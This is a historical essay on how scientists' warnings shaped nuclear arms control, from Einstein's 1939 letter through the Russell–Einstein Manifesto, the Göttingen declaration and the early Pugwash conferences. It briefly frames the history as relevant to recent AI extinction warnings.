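# Scientists' warnings and nuclear arms control, from the Russell–Einstein Manifesto to nuclear winter, and what they imply for AI extinction warnings

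## What scientists had tried before 1955, and how influence on officials can be judged

During the Cold War, scientists in several countries tried to persuade governments to limit nuclear weapons. Some wrote to presidents or sat on official committees. The best-known efforts are the Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955, the Pugwash conferences (private meetings between Eastern and Western scientists, held since 1957) and the nuclear winter studies of the 1980s, which calculated what a nuclear war would do to the climate. Admirers credit these scientists with a part in two arms control treaties, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Arms control means agreed limits on weapons or their testing, while disarmament means abolishing the weapons. There has been a new reason to study this history since 2023, when leading AI researchers began to warn publicly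 that their technology could cause human extinction.

It is hard to say how much the nuclear warnings achieved. When an official acts after a scientist's warning, the warning looks like the cause. To show that it was, historians have to find out what the official did differently and whether the official would have done it anyway. The years from 1939 to 1954 are good practice for this, because scientists tried several approaches to governments and many of the papers are now open to historians.

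Nuclear weapons came in two generations. A fission bomb, like those the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, splits the nuclei of uranium or plutonium atoms. Each split releases neutrons that split more nuclei, and this chain reaction releases as much energy as thousands of tons of TNT. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to heat and compress forms of hydrogen until their nuclei fuse. Its power has no inherent limit and is usually measured in megatons, or millions of tons of TNT. In June 1945 American scientists expected a 20,000-ton fission bomb to destroy about three square miles of a city. Four years later a memorandum from the US Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of the weapons programme, described a "Super" that would obliterate 100 square miles or more (reprinted in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*).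 Nuclear explosions also throw radioactive material into the air, which later settles on the ground as fallout, sometimes far away.

### From Einstein's letter to the Oppenheimer hearing

The first approach was private and seemingly the most successful. In the summer of 1939 the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein drafted a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt. They told him that a chain reaction in uranium now looked achievable and might lead to bombs, asked him to appoint someone to keep in touch with the physicists, and hinted that Germany was interested too. According to the Library of Congress' *Einstein's Fateful Letter* (2020), the economist Alexander Sachs, a friend of Roosevelt, feared that the letter would go unread and held it until he could see the president on 11 October. Eight days later Roosevelt (1939) wrote back to Einstein that he had convened a board to investigate.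 The physicists' first funding was $6,000, which the Carnegie Endowment (2005) calls modest.

The historian Alex Wellerstein doubts the popular account that this letter led to the bombing of Hiroshima. In *A bomb without Einstein?* (2014), he notes that Roosevelt had already heard about fission from others, and that by early 1941 the Uranium Committee, which resulted from the letter, had concluded that bombs were possible in theory but unlikely any time soon. The push came from Britain, whose own committee, code-named MAUD, judged a bomb much easier to build. Its emissary Mark Oliphant persuaded Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime research, and in late 1941 Bush and others took the work away from the Uranium Committee and sped it up. On Wellerstein's account, the bomb would probably have arrived at about the same time without the letter, though he concedes that this is a thought experiment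 about a chaotic system. The letter is the standard example of a scientists' warning that worked, but the evidence ties it much more firmly to a committee and a small grant than to a weapon.

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill in May 1944, and Roosevelt that August, to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb project and negotiate international control before an arms race began. Churchill responded that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes", according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the earliest attempts to govern atomic energy.

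In June 1945 a committee of seven at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, made a fuller case. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that secrecy could not protect the United States for more than a few years, because foreign physicists knew the basic facts, and that nobody could monopolize the world's uranium. A larger stockpile would not bring safety either, since an outnumbered enemy would be tempted to strike first. The remaining option was an international agreement, which required trust. An unannounced attack on Japan would destroy that trust, so the committee proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or a barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations. The committee estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August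 1949, so the forecast was about right.

The Franck Report was right, but it did not persuade officials. Franck carried it to Washington, where an aide told him, falsely, that Secretary of War Henry Stimson was out of town. Stimson may never have seen it, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). His advisory committee on the bomb had already recommended using the weapon without warning. Four eminent physicists on that committee's scientific panel, among them J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory, then reported that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". This complicates any claim about the influence of "the scientists", because officials who wanted scientific backing for the attack had it.

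Szilard tried again in July 1945 with *A Petition to the President of the United States*, which 69 others also signed. They asked Harry Truman, who had succeeded Roosevelt in April, not to use the bomb unless Japan knew the terms of surrender in detail and had refused them. General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, insisted that the petition go through official channels, then held it until August. Stimson's assistant filed it as secret. The Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) concludes that neither Stimson nor Truman ever read it. Unlike in most such cases, direct influence on them can therefore be ruled out. Two later lists in the same archive file sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often note when they left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that officials drew up the lists to retaliate.

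Once Hiroshima had made the bomb public, scientists organised, lobbied Congress and gave interviews. In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official, which appointed a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency. Oppenheimer taught the other consultants the physics and drafted much of the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. The consultants thought inspection alone was too weak. They wanted a United Nations authority to own the world's uranium and run every nuclear activity with a military use, leaving the rest to national governments.

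Truman gave the negotiation to the financier Bernard Baruch. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Baruch added guaranteed punishment for violators, which no country could veto. Five days after he presented his plan, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed banning the weapons first and discussing controls afterwards. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission backed Baruch's plan by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept it from going further. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. One was Stalin, who had ordered a crash bomb programme in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko as later saying he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Scientists had largely written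 the first draft of official US policy, but both countries went on building bombs.

In the last two episodes, the advice came from inside the government. After the Soviet atomic test of 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to develop the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, met at the end of October, and all the members present opposed it, as Herbert York's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* describes. In a minority statement, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". Lewis Strauss, one of the commissioners, urged Truman to develop it. In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, he argued that the bomb might be critically useful against large enemy forces, and reminded the president that some of the same advisers had recommended research on fusion in 1945.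 In January 1950 Truman ordered the work to continue, and the United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952.

In 1954 the Commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing. Excerpts in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* show questioners reading his committee's 1949 words back to him, including its statement that a super bomb "should never be produced". The Commission did not accuse him of mishandling secrets or of disloyalty. When the US energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, reversed the decision in 2022, she wrote that the Commission's leaders had wanted to "discredit Oppenheimer in public debates over nuclear weapons policy", according to the Prince George Citizen's *Oppenheimer wrongly stripped of security clearance, US says*. Other advisers could see from the case that they might lose their clearance if they opposed a weapon.

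### Five levels of official response

"The government listened" could describe both Roosevelt in 1939 and Acheson in 1946, though they did very different things. A five-level scale distinguishes such cases.

1. Officials talk about the danger. Roosevelt discussed a future arms race with Bohr in 1944 and opened no negotiation with Moscow.
2. Officials commission studies of it. Roosevelt's board of October 1939 is an example, and so is Acheson's committee.
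3. Officials change a negotiating position. In December 1945 Secretary of State James Byrnes, until then a hawk on the subject, took to Moscow a proposal that drew on a plan by Vannevar Bush.
4. Officials sign a binding agreement. Scientists had no success at this level before 1955; the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned all nuclear tests except those underground, is the first real candidate.
5. Officials change forces and war plans. Truman's decision of 1950 did this, against his advisers' wishes. Had he accepted their advice and left the hydrogen bomb unbuilt, that would have been a success for them at the same level.

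Each level generally requires more of a government than the one before, so the higher levels are better evidence that somebody took a warning seriously. But governments do not have to go through the levels in order. An official can commission a study to avoid doing anything else, and a negotiating position may be insincere. Zaidi and Dafoe interpret both Washington and Moscow as negotiating largely for propaganda by mid-1946. A treaty can also leave existing arsenals unchanged.

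### Routes of influence, and the trouble with proving it

The scale records what officials did, but not how scientists contributed. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, borrow a distinction from the political scientist James Voorhees. A group has direct influence when it affects a particular policy, as Oppenheimer did when he drafted the 1946 plan. It has indirect influence when it alters "the climate of opinion in which policy is made". The Franck Report had no visible direct influence, but members of the same Chicago circle founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that September and printed a censored version of the report the following May. Indirect influence may well be larger than direct influence, but it is also easier to claim, because a change in the climate of opinion has many causes and no specific date.

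With either kind, the aim is to estimate counterfactual influence, the difference a warning made compared with what officials would have done without it. A minor episode in Moscow shows how far good evidence can go towards answering that question. On 12 October 1946 the physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, an adviser to the Soviet delegation at the UN, wrote to his superiors that their position looked weak because they seemed to reject verification, the means by which each party to an agreement checks that the others are keeping it. Within a month Stalin had told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and had approved a proposal by his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, for permanent inspection bodies. The Wilson Center, which published the cables, presumes that the timing of Stalin's remark was no accident. That may be right, but Molotov gave Stalin a different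 reason, that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for lacking verification, and he might have added it without Skobel'tsyn's letter. The case for direct influence at the third level is decent, but it remains uncertain whether officials would have done the same without the letter. Nothing changed at the fifth level, since the Soviet bomb programme continued.

Two ways scientists can reach officials recur in the later cases. One is political cover, the protection a respected outside authority gives an official who wants to raise a subject that could damage a career. An American official who proposed to stop nuclear tests in the early 1950s risked looking soft on communism. If a Nobel laureate had already said publicly that the tests endangered health, the official could present the proposal as an answer to a scientific question. Such protection presumably mattered more after the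 Oppenheimer hearing. But it works only while the official's rivals respect the authority, and many did not. Zaidi and Dafoe collect some of the insults. The diplomat George Kennan found the atomic scientists as politically innocent as "six-year-old maidens", Truman called Oppenheimer a "cry-baby scientist", and a congressional committee in 1948 denounced the physicist Edward Condon as a weak link in atomic security.

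The other route is Track II diplomacy, in which well-connected people from rival states hold unofficial talks, speak for themselves and report back informally. Because they do not represent their governments, they can try out an idea that a diplomat could not mention without seeming to offer it, and a government that dislikes the idea can disown the conversation. The participants need to be close enough to power for their reports to matter, but far enough away that their governments can disown them. Governments can upset this balance by giving them instructions.

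Influence of this sort is difficult to prove, partly because deniable conversations leave little record. Kraft and colleagues add that many of the relevant government papers are still classified, and that people in or near Pugwash wrote several of its existing histories. Opened archives only partly solve these problems. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*, describe what Matthew Evangelista found in files in Moscow. One of his most valuable documents was a 1972 report by the head of the Soviet Pugwash group, who had good reason to overstate the group's achievements because he was trying to keep the government's support.

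Praise from leaders is not much more reliable as evidence of influence. Kraft and colleagues treat acknowledgements of Pugwash by Henry Kissinger and Mikhail Gorbachev as a sign that it mattered politically. That is reasonable up to a point, but praise takes little effort and can be useful to the person who gives it. In an early example, the American government issued its official account of the bomb project in 1945 and slipped a reproduction of Einstein's letter into many of the early copies. Wellerstein reads this as self-justification, since few people would argue if a famous pacifist had thought the bomb necessary. Officials exaggerated a scientist's influence, and the exaggeration has lasted.

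Scientists' influence on officials is also hard to judge because events often push officials in the same direction. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, Castle Bravo, produced a far larger explosion than its designers expected. Its fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat outside the exclusion zone, and one of them died. Newspapers around the world covered the story, and governments that had kept hydrogen bombs secret had to answer questions about them. The Russell–Einstein Manifesto appeared sixteen months later, so any estimate of how much it added to the alarm of the late 1950s has to exclude the alarm the test had already caused.

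## The Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955

The United States tested the Castle Bravo bomb at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. Its force was about 15 megatons, some two and a half times the prediction. Fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon No. 5, and its radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Part of the boat's catch had already gone to market. Police ordered the destruction of a thousand tons of other fish that had been mixed with it, and prices halved overnight, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in annihilation*. In February 1955 the US Atomic Energy Commission published an account of the bomb's effects. The British MP Emrys Hughes told the House of Commons that, on the commission's figures, the explosion had contaminated 7,000 square miles (nearly the size of Wales), according to Hansard (1955), the official record of Parliament.

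Most people had been able to think of the hydrogen bomb as a bigger means of destroying a city, but now they had to reckon with the fact that it could kill people far from any target.

### From a broadcast to eleven signatures

The British philosopher and mathematician Bertrand Russell, then 82, discussed the danger of nuclear war in "Man's Peril", a BBC radio talk on 23 December 1954. He drew on the testimony of scientists and military strategists, and suggested that neutral states appoint a commission to study the effects of a nuclear war, according to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*. He hoped India would sponsor the commission and proposed the idea to the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, in London in February 1955, but India backed away in late March. Until then, Russell seems to have thought the commission more promising than the scientists'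 declaration that people remember him for, according to *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement in the Mid-1950s* by Andrew Bone, an editor of his papers.

The declaration grew out of a letter from Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French Nobel laureate and a Communist. He was president of the World Peace Council and the World Federation of Scientific Workers, both of which many in the West distrusted as pro-Soviet. In January 1955 he asked Russell to support an international conference of scientists that would prepare a statement on nuclear war. Russell preferred "a declaration by a small number of eminent men" with different political views. He proposed this to Albert Einstein on 11 February (BRACERS, 2014). Einstein replied that "politically tinged people like Joliot" could perhaps sign if people from the other side offset them.

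Russell could deal with Communists at less risk than most. He had attacked Bolshevism in a 1920 book, and the Foreign Office had asked him to help persuade Berliners to hold out during the Soviet blockade.

Russell still had to make concessions to keep Joliot-Curie's support. The Communist peace organisations wanted governments to ban nuclear weapons first, while the West wanted inspection first, much the same disagreement that had helped to defeat the Baruch Plan. Russell thought a ban would achieve little, because both sides would start making bombs again as soon as a war began. He nevertheless included a paragraph welcoming an agreement to renounce the weapons, and admitted to the American geneticist Hermann Muller that he had felt obliged "to conciliate Communist opinion". Muller signed only after Russell let him add a footnote stating his reservations about that paragraph. In April Russell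 met Eric Burhop, a London physicist who was Joliot-Curie's main contact in Britain. The revised draft no longer mentioned a neutral commission, and it opened with a call for scientists to meet in conference, which they did at Pugwash in Canada two years later.

On 5 April Russell sent the draft to Einstein, and then to seventeen other scientists. Einstein signed on 11 April and died on the 18th. After that nobody could change the substance without removing his name. Joliot-Curie accepted this in principle when he met Russell in Paris, but he pressed for more amendments until the eve of publication and got only footnotes. One limited the renunciation of war to disputes between states, presumably to leave room for revolutions.

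Other scientists objected to signing alongside Communists or people from the East. The American chemist Harold Urey told Russell that he did not mind Communists from Communist countries but disliked those from democracies. The Swedish physicist Manne Siegbahn complained that the East had misused peace resolutions as propaganda. Otto Hahn, the German chemist who had helped discover fission, refused because he thought so many Communist or Eastern co-signatories would harm a declaration he was planning himself. Russell also failed to get the Soviet, Chinese and Indian signatures he wanted. For the Soviet signature, he had approached the scientist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, who had advised his country's UN delegation in 1946. The only signatory from the Eastern bloc was the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld, so the political balance was largely among people living in the West.

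Russell presented the statement to reporters at Caxton Hall in London on 9 July 1955. Some scientists had yet to reply, and early counts of the signatories differ. Russell's manuscript notes for the press conference give "8 eminent scientists & self", while a minister in the Commons two days later spoke of seven scientists. The first release omitted the physicist Max Born by mistake, according to McMaster University's *I am gladly willing to sign your excellent statement*. The final list has eleven names, nine of them Nobel laureates. The news that Einstein had signed in the last week of his life helped the launch gain newspaper coverage around the world. Some commentators were hostile, including scientists who had declined to sign.

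### What the signatories claimed, and what they asked for

Russell first called the manifesto *A statement on nuclear weapons* (1955). In it he wrote that it was now possible to make a bomb 2,500 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. The Hiroshima bomb was usually put at 20,000 tons of TNT at the time, so this meant 50 megatons, and the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of about that size in 1961. He added that such a bomb, if set off near the ground or under water, would send radioactive particles into the upper air. They would sink slowly and come down as dust or rain, and nobody knew how far they might spread.

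Russell then made a careful claim about extinction. He wrote that the best authorities agreed unanimously that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race". None of them would say that the worst results were certain, only that they were possible and that no one could be sure of avoiding them. Experts who agree only that something is possible are agreeing on fairly little, and Russell's claim is defensible as a description of what they knew in 1955.

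The passages that people were most likely to quote are less cautious. The Russell–Einstein Manifesto first describes "universal death" as something that "is feared" if many bombs are used, but a few paragraphs later it presents a choice between ending the human race and renouncing war. The closing resolution states without qualification that nuclear weapons "threaten the continued existence of mankind". Russell's press release described the extermination of the human race by radioactive clouds as "a very real danger".

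Russell gave no number of bombs that would be enough, no radiation dose and no probability, and he did not name his authorities. He also wrote that "the men who know most are the most gloomy", which no reader could check. The argument therefore depended heavily on the signatories' standing, which helps explain why he took such trouble over the list.

The Russell–Einstein Manifesto's requests were mild for so grave a warning. It called on scientists to hold a conference, and on governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war could not further their purposes and to find peaceful means of settling their disputes. Russell thought that humanity had to abolish war and that this would require "distasteful limitations of national sovereignty", but he did not explain how governments might agree to them. He welcomed the abolition of hydrogen bombs only as a first step that would reduce tension.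 Jason Dawsey, in the National WWII Museum's *Standing against "Universal Death"*, finds little in the text for readers who wondered what ordinary people could do.

Historians sometimes credit the signatories with more specific demands than the manifesto makes. Kraft and Sachse (2020), for example, write in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* that the signatories called for an end to nuclear tests. The manifesto contains no such demand, and Bone describes Russell in 1955 as reluctant even to press for a halt to testing.

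Russell also wrote a covering letter to heads of state, which BRACERS dates to 28 June. In it he expressed his "earnest hope that you will give public expression to your opinion" on the problem. This is a request for talk, the first level on the five-level scale. A government could fully comply without commissioning a study or giving up any weapons.

### What governments already knew

According to the manifesto, "many men in positions of authority" had not realised what a nuclear war would involve. Some probably had not, but by July 1955 British government leaders had read a great deal about it.

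During the winter of 1954–55 William Strath, the head of the British government's Central War Plans Secretariat, led a secret study for the Cabinet's Home Defence Committee. Hall (2026) describes the study in *A Threat of the Utmost Gravity to our Survival as a Nation*. Strath's group imagined a Soviet attack with ten hydrogen bombs of ten megatons each, aimed mainly at large population centres. They estimated that an attack without warning would kill 12 million people and seriously injure or disable four million more, together nearly a third of the population. Fallout from a single bomb would make an area 100 to 200 miles long very dangerous, so almost nowhere in a country the size of Britain would be safe.

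The group expected that survivors would have to stay in shelters for about a week with their own food, water and warm clothing. The government could not afford to build enough shelters, so householders and employers would have to provide them. Evacuating the cities early might set off an uncontrolled flight, which would be more dangerous than staying put. The group foresaw "complete chaos for a time" in the worst areas and doubted that the country could carry on a war at all.

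Senior officials accepted these conclusions. On 25 March 1955 Norman Brook, the Cabinet Secretary, recorded their comments in a note reproduced in The National Archives' *Fall-out from a hydrogen bomb*. The chiefs of staff expected the hydrogen bomb to be used in any future war in which the United Kingdom was attacked. Brook therefore recommended ending home defence preparations that were useful only in a war without it. He also thought it unrealistic to keep planning for Britain to be a wartime supply base. The chiefs of staff already believed what Russell would ask governments to recognise in July, that any world war would be a nuclear one. British officials were proposing changes to war plans, the fifth level on the scale, because of a study they had commissioned themselves.

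The Bikini test seems to have prompted the work. R. A. Butler, by then home secretary, told the Commons in 1958 that studies of a thermonuclear attack on Britain had been under way since the Bikini results became available, according to Hansard.

The public heard less. Brook advised ministers not to "impress the public with the dangers of thermo-nuclear war" until they could also offer measures of protection, and Strath's report stayed secret until 2002. But ministers did acknowledge some of the danger publicly. On 1 March 1955 Winston Churchill, the prime minister, asked the Commons to approve a defence policy that included building a hydrogen bomb. He said the bomb had placed mankind in a situation "both measureless and laden with doom", described how fallout could poison people directly and through their food, and said there was no absolute defence against the weapon.

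Churchill and Russell largely agreed about the danger but disagreed about what followed from it. Churchill thought fear would keep the peace, and that safety would be "the sturdy child of terror". He even found some comfort in fallout, because it made the huge, thinly populated Soviet Union almost as vulnerable as crowded Britain. He conceded that this reasoning did not cover a lunatic or a dictator in the mood of Hitler in his last bunker. Russell sometimes came close to Churchill's view. In an unpublished paper written later in 1955, after a failed meeting of foreign ministers, he wrote that peace had been preserved because both sides had nuclear weapons.

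In the same speech, Churchill disclosed that he had asked the broadcasting authorities to keep discussions of the bomb off the BBC and television, partly because he feared panic, and that they had "very willingly accepted". The request did not stop all discussion, since "Man's Peril" had aired about ten weeks earlier and Russell had debated nuclear strategy on the BBC's overseas service in February. Still, Churchill was discouraging radio discussion of facts that he was willing to present in Parliament.

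Speaking out was riskier in Moscow. In March 1954 the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, referred to "a new world war, which with modern weapons means the end of world civilization", as quoted in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Hydrogen Bomb*. According to Time's *The Cold War*, this was news to Russians, because Soviet leaders had told them for years that another war would destroy capitalism and leave the Communist world standing. Malenkov's rivals insisted on the old doctrine, and he returned to it within weeks. Bone thinks the charge of defeatism seriously weakened him before his forced resignation in February 1955. Other causes contributed to his fall, but the episode gave his colleagues little reason to repeat the remark.

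Soviet weapons physicists had meanwhile gone further than Malenkov. In the spring of 1954 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb programme, and several colleagues drafted an article warning that a war with hydrogen bombs threatened all life on earth. It went to the leadership, which did not allow publication. The manifesto's central claim had thus reached the Kremlin more than a year before the manifesto was released at Caxton Hall.

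This evidence strongly suggests that officials in 1955 did not regard the danger as a fringe concern. The evidence that they took extinction seriously is weaker, since Strath's group examined only the collapse of one country and Churchill had no estimate behind his talk of "doom". But leaders in both London and Moscow knew that a nuclear war would be ruinous, even if it did not cause extinction. They resisted either open discussion of the danger or the conclusion that they should do without the bomb.

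### The replies from governments

The manifesto came up in the House of Commons two days after its launch. Arthur Henderson, a Labour MP, was pressing the government to support an American proposal for a United Nations inquiry into the effects of radiation, and asked whether the minister had seen the scientists' statement. Robin Turton, a junior Foreign Office minister, replied that the foreign secretary had "noted" it. According to Hansard, he added that the government was "well aware of the terrible consequences of nuclear warfare" and had made sure the public understood them, which he said had unfortunately not always been the case behind the Iron Curtain. Given Brook's advice on publicity in March, Turton's answer was only partly candid.

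Anthony Eden, who had succeeded Churchill as prime minister in April, wrote to Russell on 14 July that only abolishing war could "finally remove the perils" facing humanity, according to BRACERS. He agreed with the manifesto's main conclusion, but British policy did not change. On 19 July Butler, answering for Eden, refused to call off the planned British hydrogen bomb test, according to Hansard. On 25 July the Foreign Office declined in the Commons to propose that all governments suspend their tests for a year while the UN inquiry took place. In December Eden told MPs that he did not intend to depart from the decision to make the bomb. Britain first tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957.

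Canada gave the fullest reply recorded in Russell's papers. Lester Pearson, the minister for external affairs, told the House of Commons in Ottawa on 11 July that nuclear weapons were both a deterrent to war and a danger to all humanity. On 22 July an official writing for the prime minister repeated the point about deterrence to Russell and said that Canada was committed to seeking a "more positive and permanent solution", according to BRACERS. The French embassy acknowledged receipt. The record is too thin to show whether Washington or Moscow, the capitals that mattered most, replied.

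Russell had asked for public expressions of opinion. Pearson gave one, and Eden gave his privately. This was a success at the first level, and the manifesto probably caused it, because neither man would have written or spoken on those days without it. But the success was very small, since both men could agree that war was intolerable and still keep their existing policies.

The leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France met in Geneva on 18 July, nine days after the manifesto's launch. The Western governments had sent their invitations in May, so the manifesto did not prompt the summit. Nor did the leaders need it to put the hydrogen bomb on the agenda. Churchill had said in March that he had long hoped for a top-level conference where leaders could discuss the bomb "plainly and bluntly". Some of those at Geneva may have had the manifesto in mind, but the British and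 Canadian replies do not connect it with the summit, and any effect on the talks is a guess.

The UN radiation inquiry is a weaker candidate than it first appears, because the American proposal for it came before the manifesto. Ministers in London had already answered a question about the proposal on 6 July, three days before the press conference. The General Assembly set up a scientific committee on radiation that December, a response at the second level. Henderson used the manifesto as an extra argument for an effort already under way. It gave him some political cover, though an opposition MP asking about radiation in 1955 did not need much.

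Even the conference of scientists could have started another way. Joseph Rotblat, who signed the manifesto, recalls in *The early days of Pugwash* in Physics Today that by 1955 he and the Russian-born American biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch had worked out an agenda for an East–West meeting. But he credits Russell with starting the movement, and without prominent sponsors or a Soviet commitment to attend, the meeting might never have taken place.

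### Mainau and Göttingen

The Communists on Russell's list may explain the weak official response, and a second declaration provides a rough test of this. On 15 July 1955, six days after Caxton Hall, eighteen Nobel laureates issued a very similar warning from the island of Mainau in Lake Constance, during a meeting in nearby Lindau. Born and Hahn had organised it and restricted the original sponsors to scientists with a strong Western orientation. Bone writes that Infeld, himself from Communist Poland, had told Born how important it would be to have an initiative from Western scholars "not mixed with those who are known to be communists".

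The Mainau laureates warned that nuclear war could destroy whole peoples and appealed to all nations to renounce force, but they drew little official response. Their declaration may have suffered because newspapers had already covered the subject that week, so the comparison with the Russell–Einstein Manifesto is imperfect. Even so, the laureates' respectable politics were evidently not enough to make governments answer.

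Two years later, in April 1957, the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, described tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kinds meant for the battlefield, as little more than a further development of artillery. His government was considering them for its new army. On 12 April eighteen of the country's leading nuclear scientists, including Born, Hahn, Werner Heisenberg and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, responded with the Göttingen declaration. They pointed out that a single tactical weapon could have an effect like that of the Hiroshima bomb. They urged West Germany to give up nuclear weapons of every kind voluntarily, and declared that none of them would take any part in making, testing or using one.

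Adenauer answered at once that judging such questions required knowledge these gentlemen did not have. Within a week he had changed his tone and received five of them at the chancellery, with his defence minister and senior officers present. Their joint communiqué stated that West Germany would not produce nuclear weapons and that the government therefore had no reason to ask the scientists to work on them. Adenauer had already renounced the production of nuclear weapons on West German soil in 1954, so this was not a new concession. The communiqué also did not change the plan to give the army launchers for warheads that stayed in American custody.

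The Bundestag, the West German parliament, debated the matter in May 1957, and the opposition Social Democrats made it an issue in that year's election. Adenauer's Christian Democrats won an absolute majority in September. In March 1958, after several days of bitter debate, that majority voted to equip the army with the most modern weapons as part of NATO, which meant weapons able to carry nuclear warheads. The Göttingen scientists had prompted a great deal of talk and the restatement of an existing promise, but they failed to stop the decision they opposed.

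The Göttingen scientists did get a head of government to respond within days and spend hours with them, which neither declaration of 1955 achieved. They had addressed one government about one decision it had not yet made, a few months before an election. Eden could agree with Russell that war must be abolished and go on building a bomb, but Adenauer would have had to drop a policy to agree with his physicists, and he could not easily ignore them so close to a vote. The difference cannot be explained by fame, since Einstein had signed the manifesto and the Mainau sponsors were all Nobel laureates, or by a more alarming message, since the Göttingen scientists did not predict the end of the human race.

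The scientists had also promised not to help build bombs. It is harder to judge how much this influenced Adenauer. He wanted their help with civil nuclear power, and a quarrel with nearly all the country's best-known physicists was embarrassing. But his government did not need them to build bombs, because the warheads were to come from the United States.

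## The Pugwash conferences and the officials who distrusted them, 1957–1963

In July 1957, three months after the Göttingen physicists publicly challenged Adenauer, 22 scientists from ten countries met in private at a lodge in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia. Russell had called for the conference in 1955.

The organisers had meant to hold the conference in New Delhi that January, but the Suez crisis made travel too uncertain. They fell back on Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American industrialist with interests in steel, coal and railways. Within days of the manifesto's launch, Eaton had written to Russell offering to pay for a conference if it met at his lodge in Pugwash, his home village. Sachse (2020), in *Patronage Impossible*, writes that Russell's circle had at first found this condition unacceptable, and felt the same about an offer from the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis, who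 wanted them to meet in Monte Carlo. Now they took Eaton's money, but insisted on keeping the conference separate from the other retreats he ran at the lodge.

The Soviet Communist Party approved a delegation of four. Aleksandr Topchiev, a chemist and senior official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, led it, accompanied by Skobel'tsyn and the biophysicist Aleksandr Kuzin. The fourth member, Vladimir Pavlichenko, was officially a translator but monitored the meeting for the KGB. The historian Fabian Lüscher, who has read Topchiev's reports home, studies the Soviet group in *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020). Although Russell had told Topchiev beforehand that disputed political questions would stay off the agenda, they came up. Topchiev told the Academy about fierce disagreements, especially between the Americans and the Soviets, but added that scientists from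 different systems could find "a common language" on the vital interests of mankind.

That December a Continuing Committee of five took charge of further meetings, choosing the places, subjects and guests. Its members were Russell, Rotblat, Rabinowitch, Skobel'tsyn and Cecil Powell, a British physicist who had signed the manifesto. Pugwash had no formal membership. Anyone who had attended a conference was a "Pugwashite", but might never be invited again. By the tenth conference, in London in 1962, attendance had grown to 175.

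### The working rules

The manifesto had addressed both governments and the public, and at first the conferences did so to some extent. The third conference, held in Austria in September 1958, ended with a declaration on war, bomb tests and the duties of scientists, which the participants presented to about 10,000 people in Vienna. But they did most of their work in private, under rules that made it easier for people close to governments to attend.

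Participants spoke only for themselves, so a scientist who sat on a presidential committee could explore an idea without committing anyone. Governments benefited as well. In 1965 British officials learned that the State Department sent no official representative, so that it could more easily "disown the conclusions of a particularly unsatisfactory meeting", though it discreetly briefed the Americans who went. Paul Rubinson, whose study of the American group is in the same volume, found this in the British files. Speaking only for themselves presumably also helped people whose governments did not recognise each other. A Chinese scientist attended the first meeting, at a time when the United States had no diplomatic relations with Beijing.

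The sessions were closed, and nobody was supposed to attribute a remark to a speaker outside the room. An American adviser could therefore admit a weakness in Washington's position without it being reported in a newspaper or having to explain it to a congressional committee. The organisers also set aside small rooms for impromptu talks and arranged concerts, picnics and walks, where people could talk more freely. Confidentiality shielded Soviet participants from the Western press, however, but hardly from their own superiors, because they had to report to the Academy and the Party, and Pavlichenko was usually nearby.

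Participants then took what they had learned to their contacts in government. This gave government advisers a reason to attend, because they could help their government by reporting private conversations with Russians, without criticising it in public as they would by signing an open letter. Jerome Wiesner, an electronics expert at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who sat on President Eisenhower's Science Advisory Committee, attended the second conference, at Lac Beauport in Quebec in 1958, and reported to the committee and the president when he returned. The organisers also mailed proceedings to heads of government, and most conferences issued a public statement. These statements later caused much of the trouble with Washington.

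The organisers justified all this by saying that scientists shared a language and could put national loyalties aside. Kraft and Sachse call these claims myths, but indispensable ones, because they gave scientists a reason to come and to keep coming when the discussions turned bitter.

### Officials in Moscow, Washington and London

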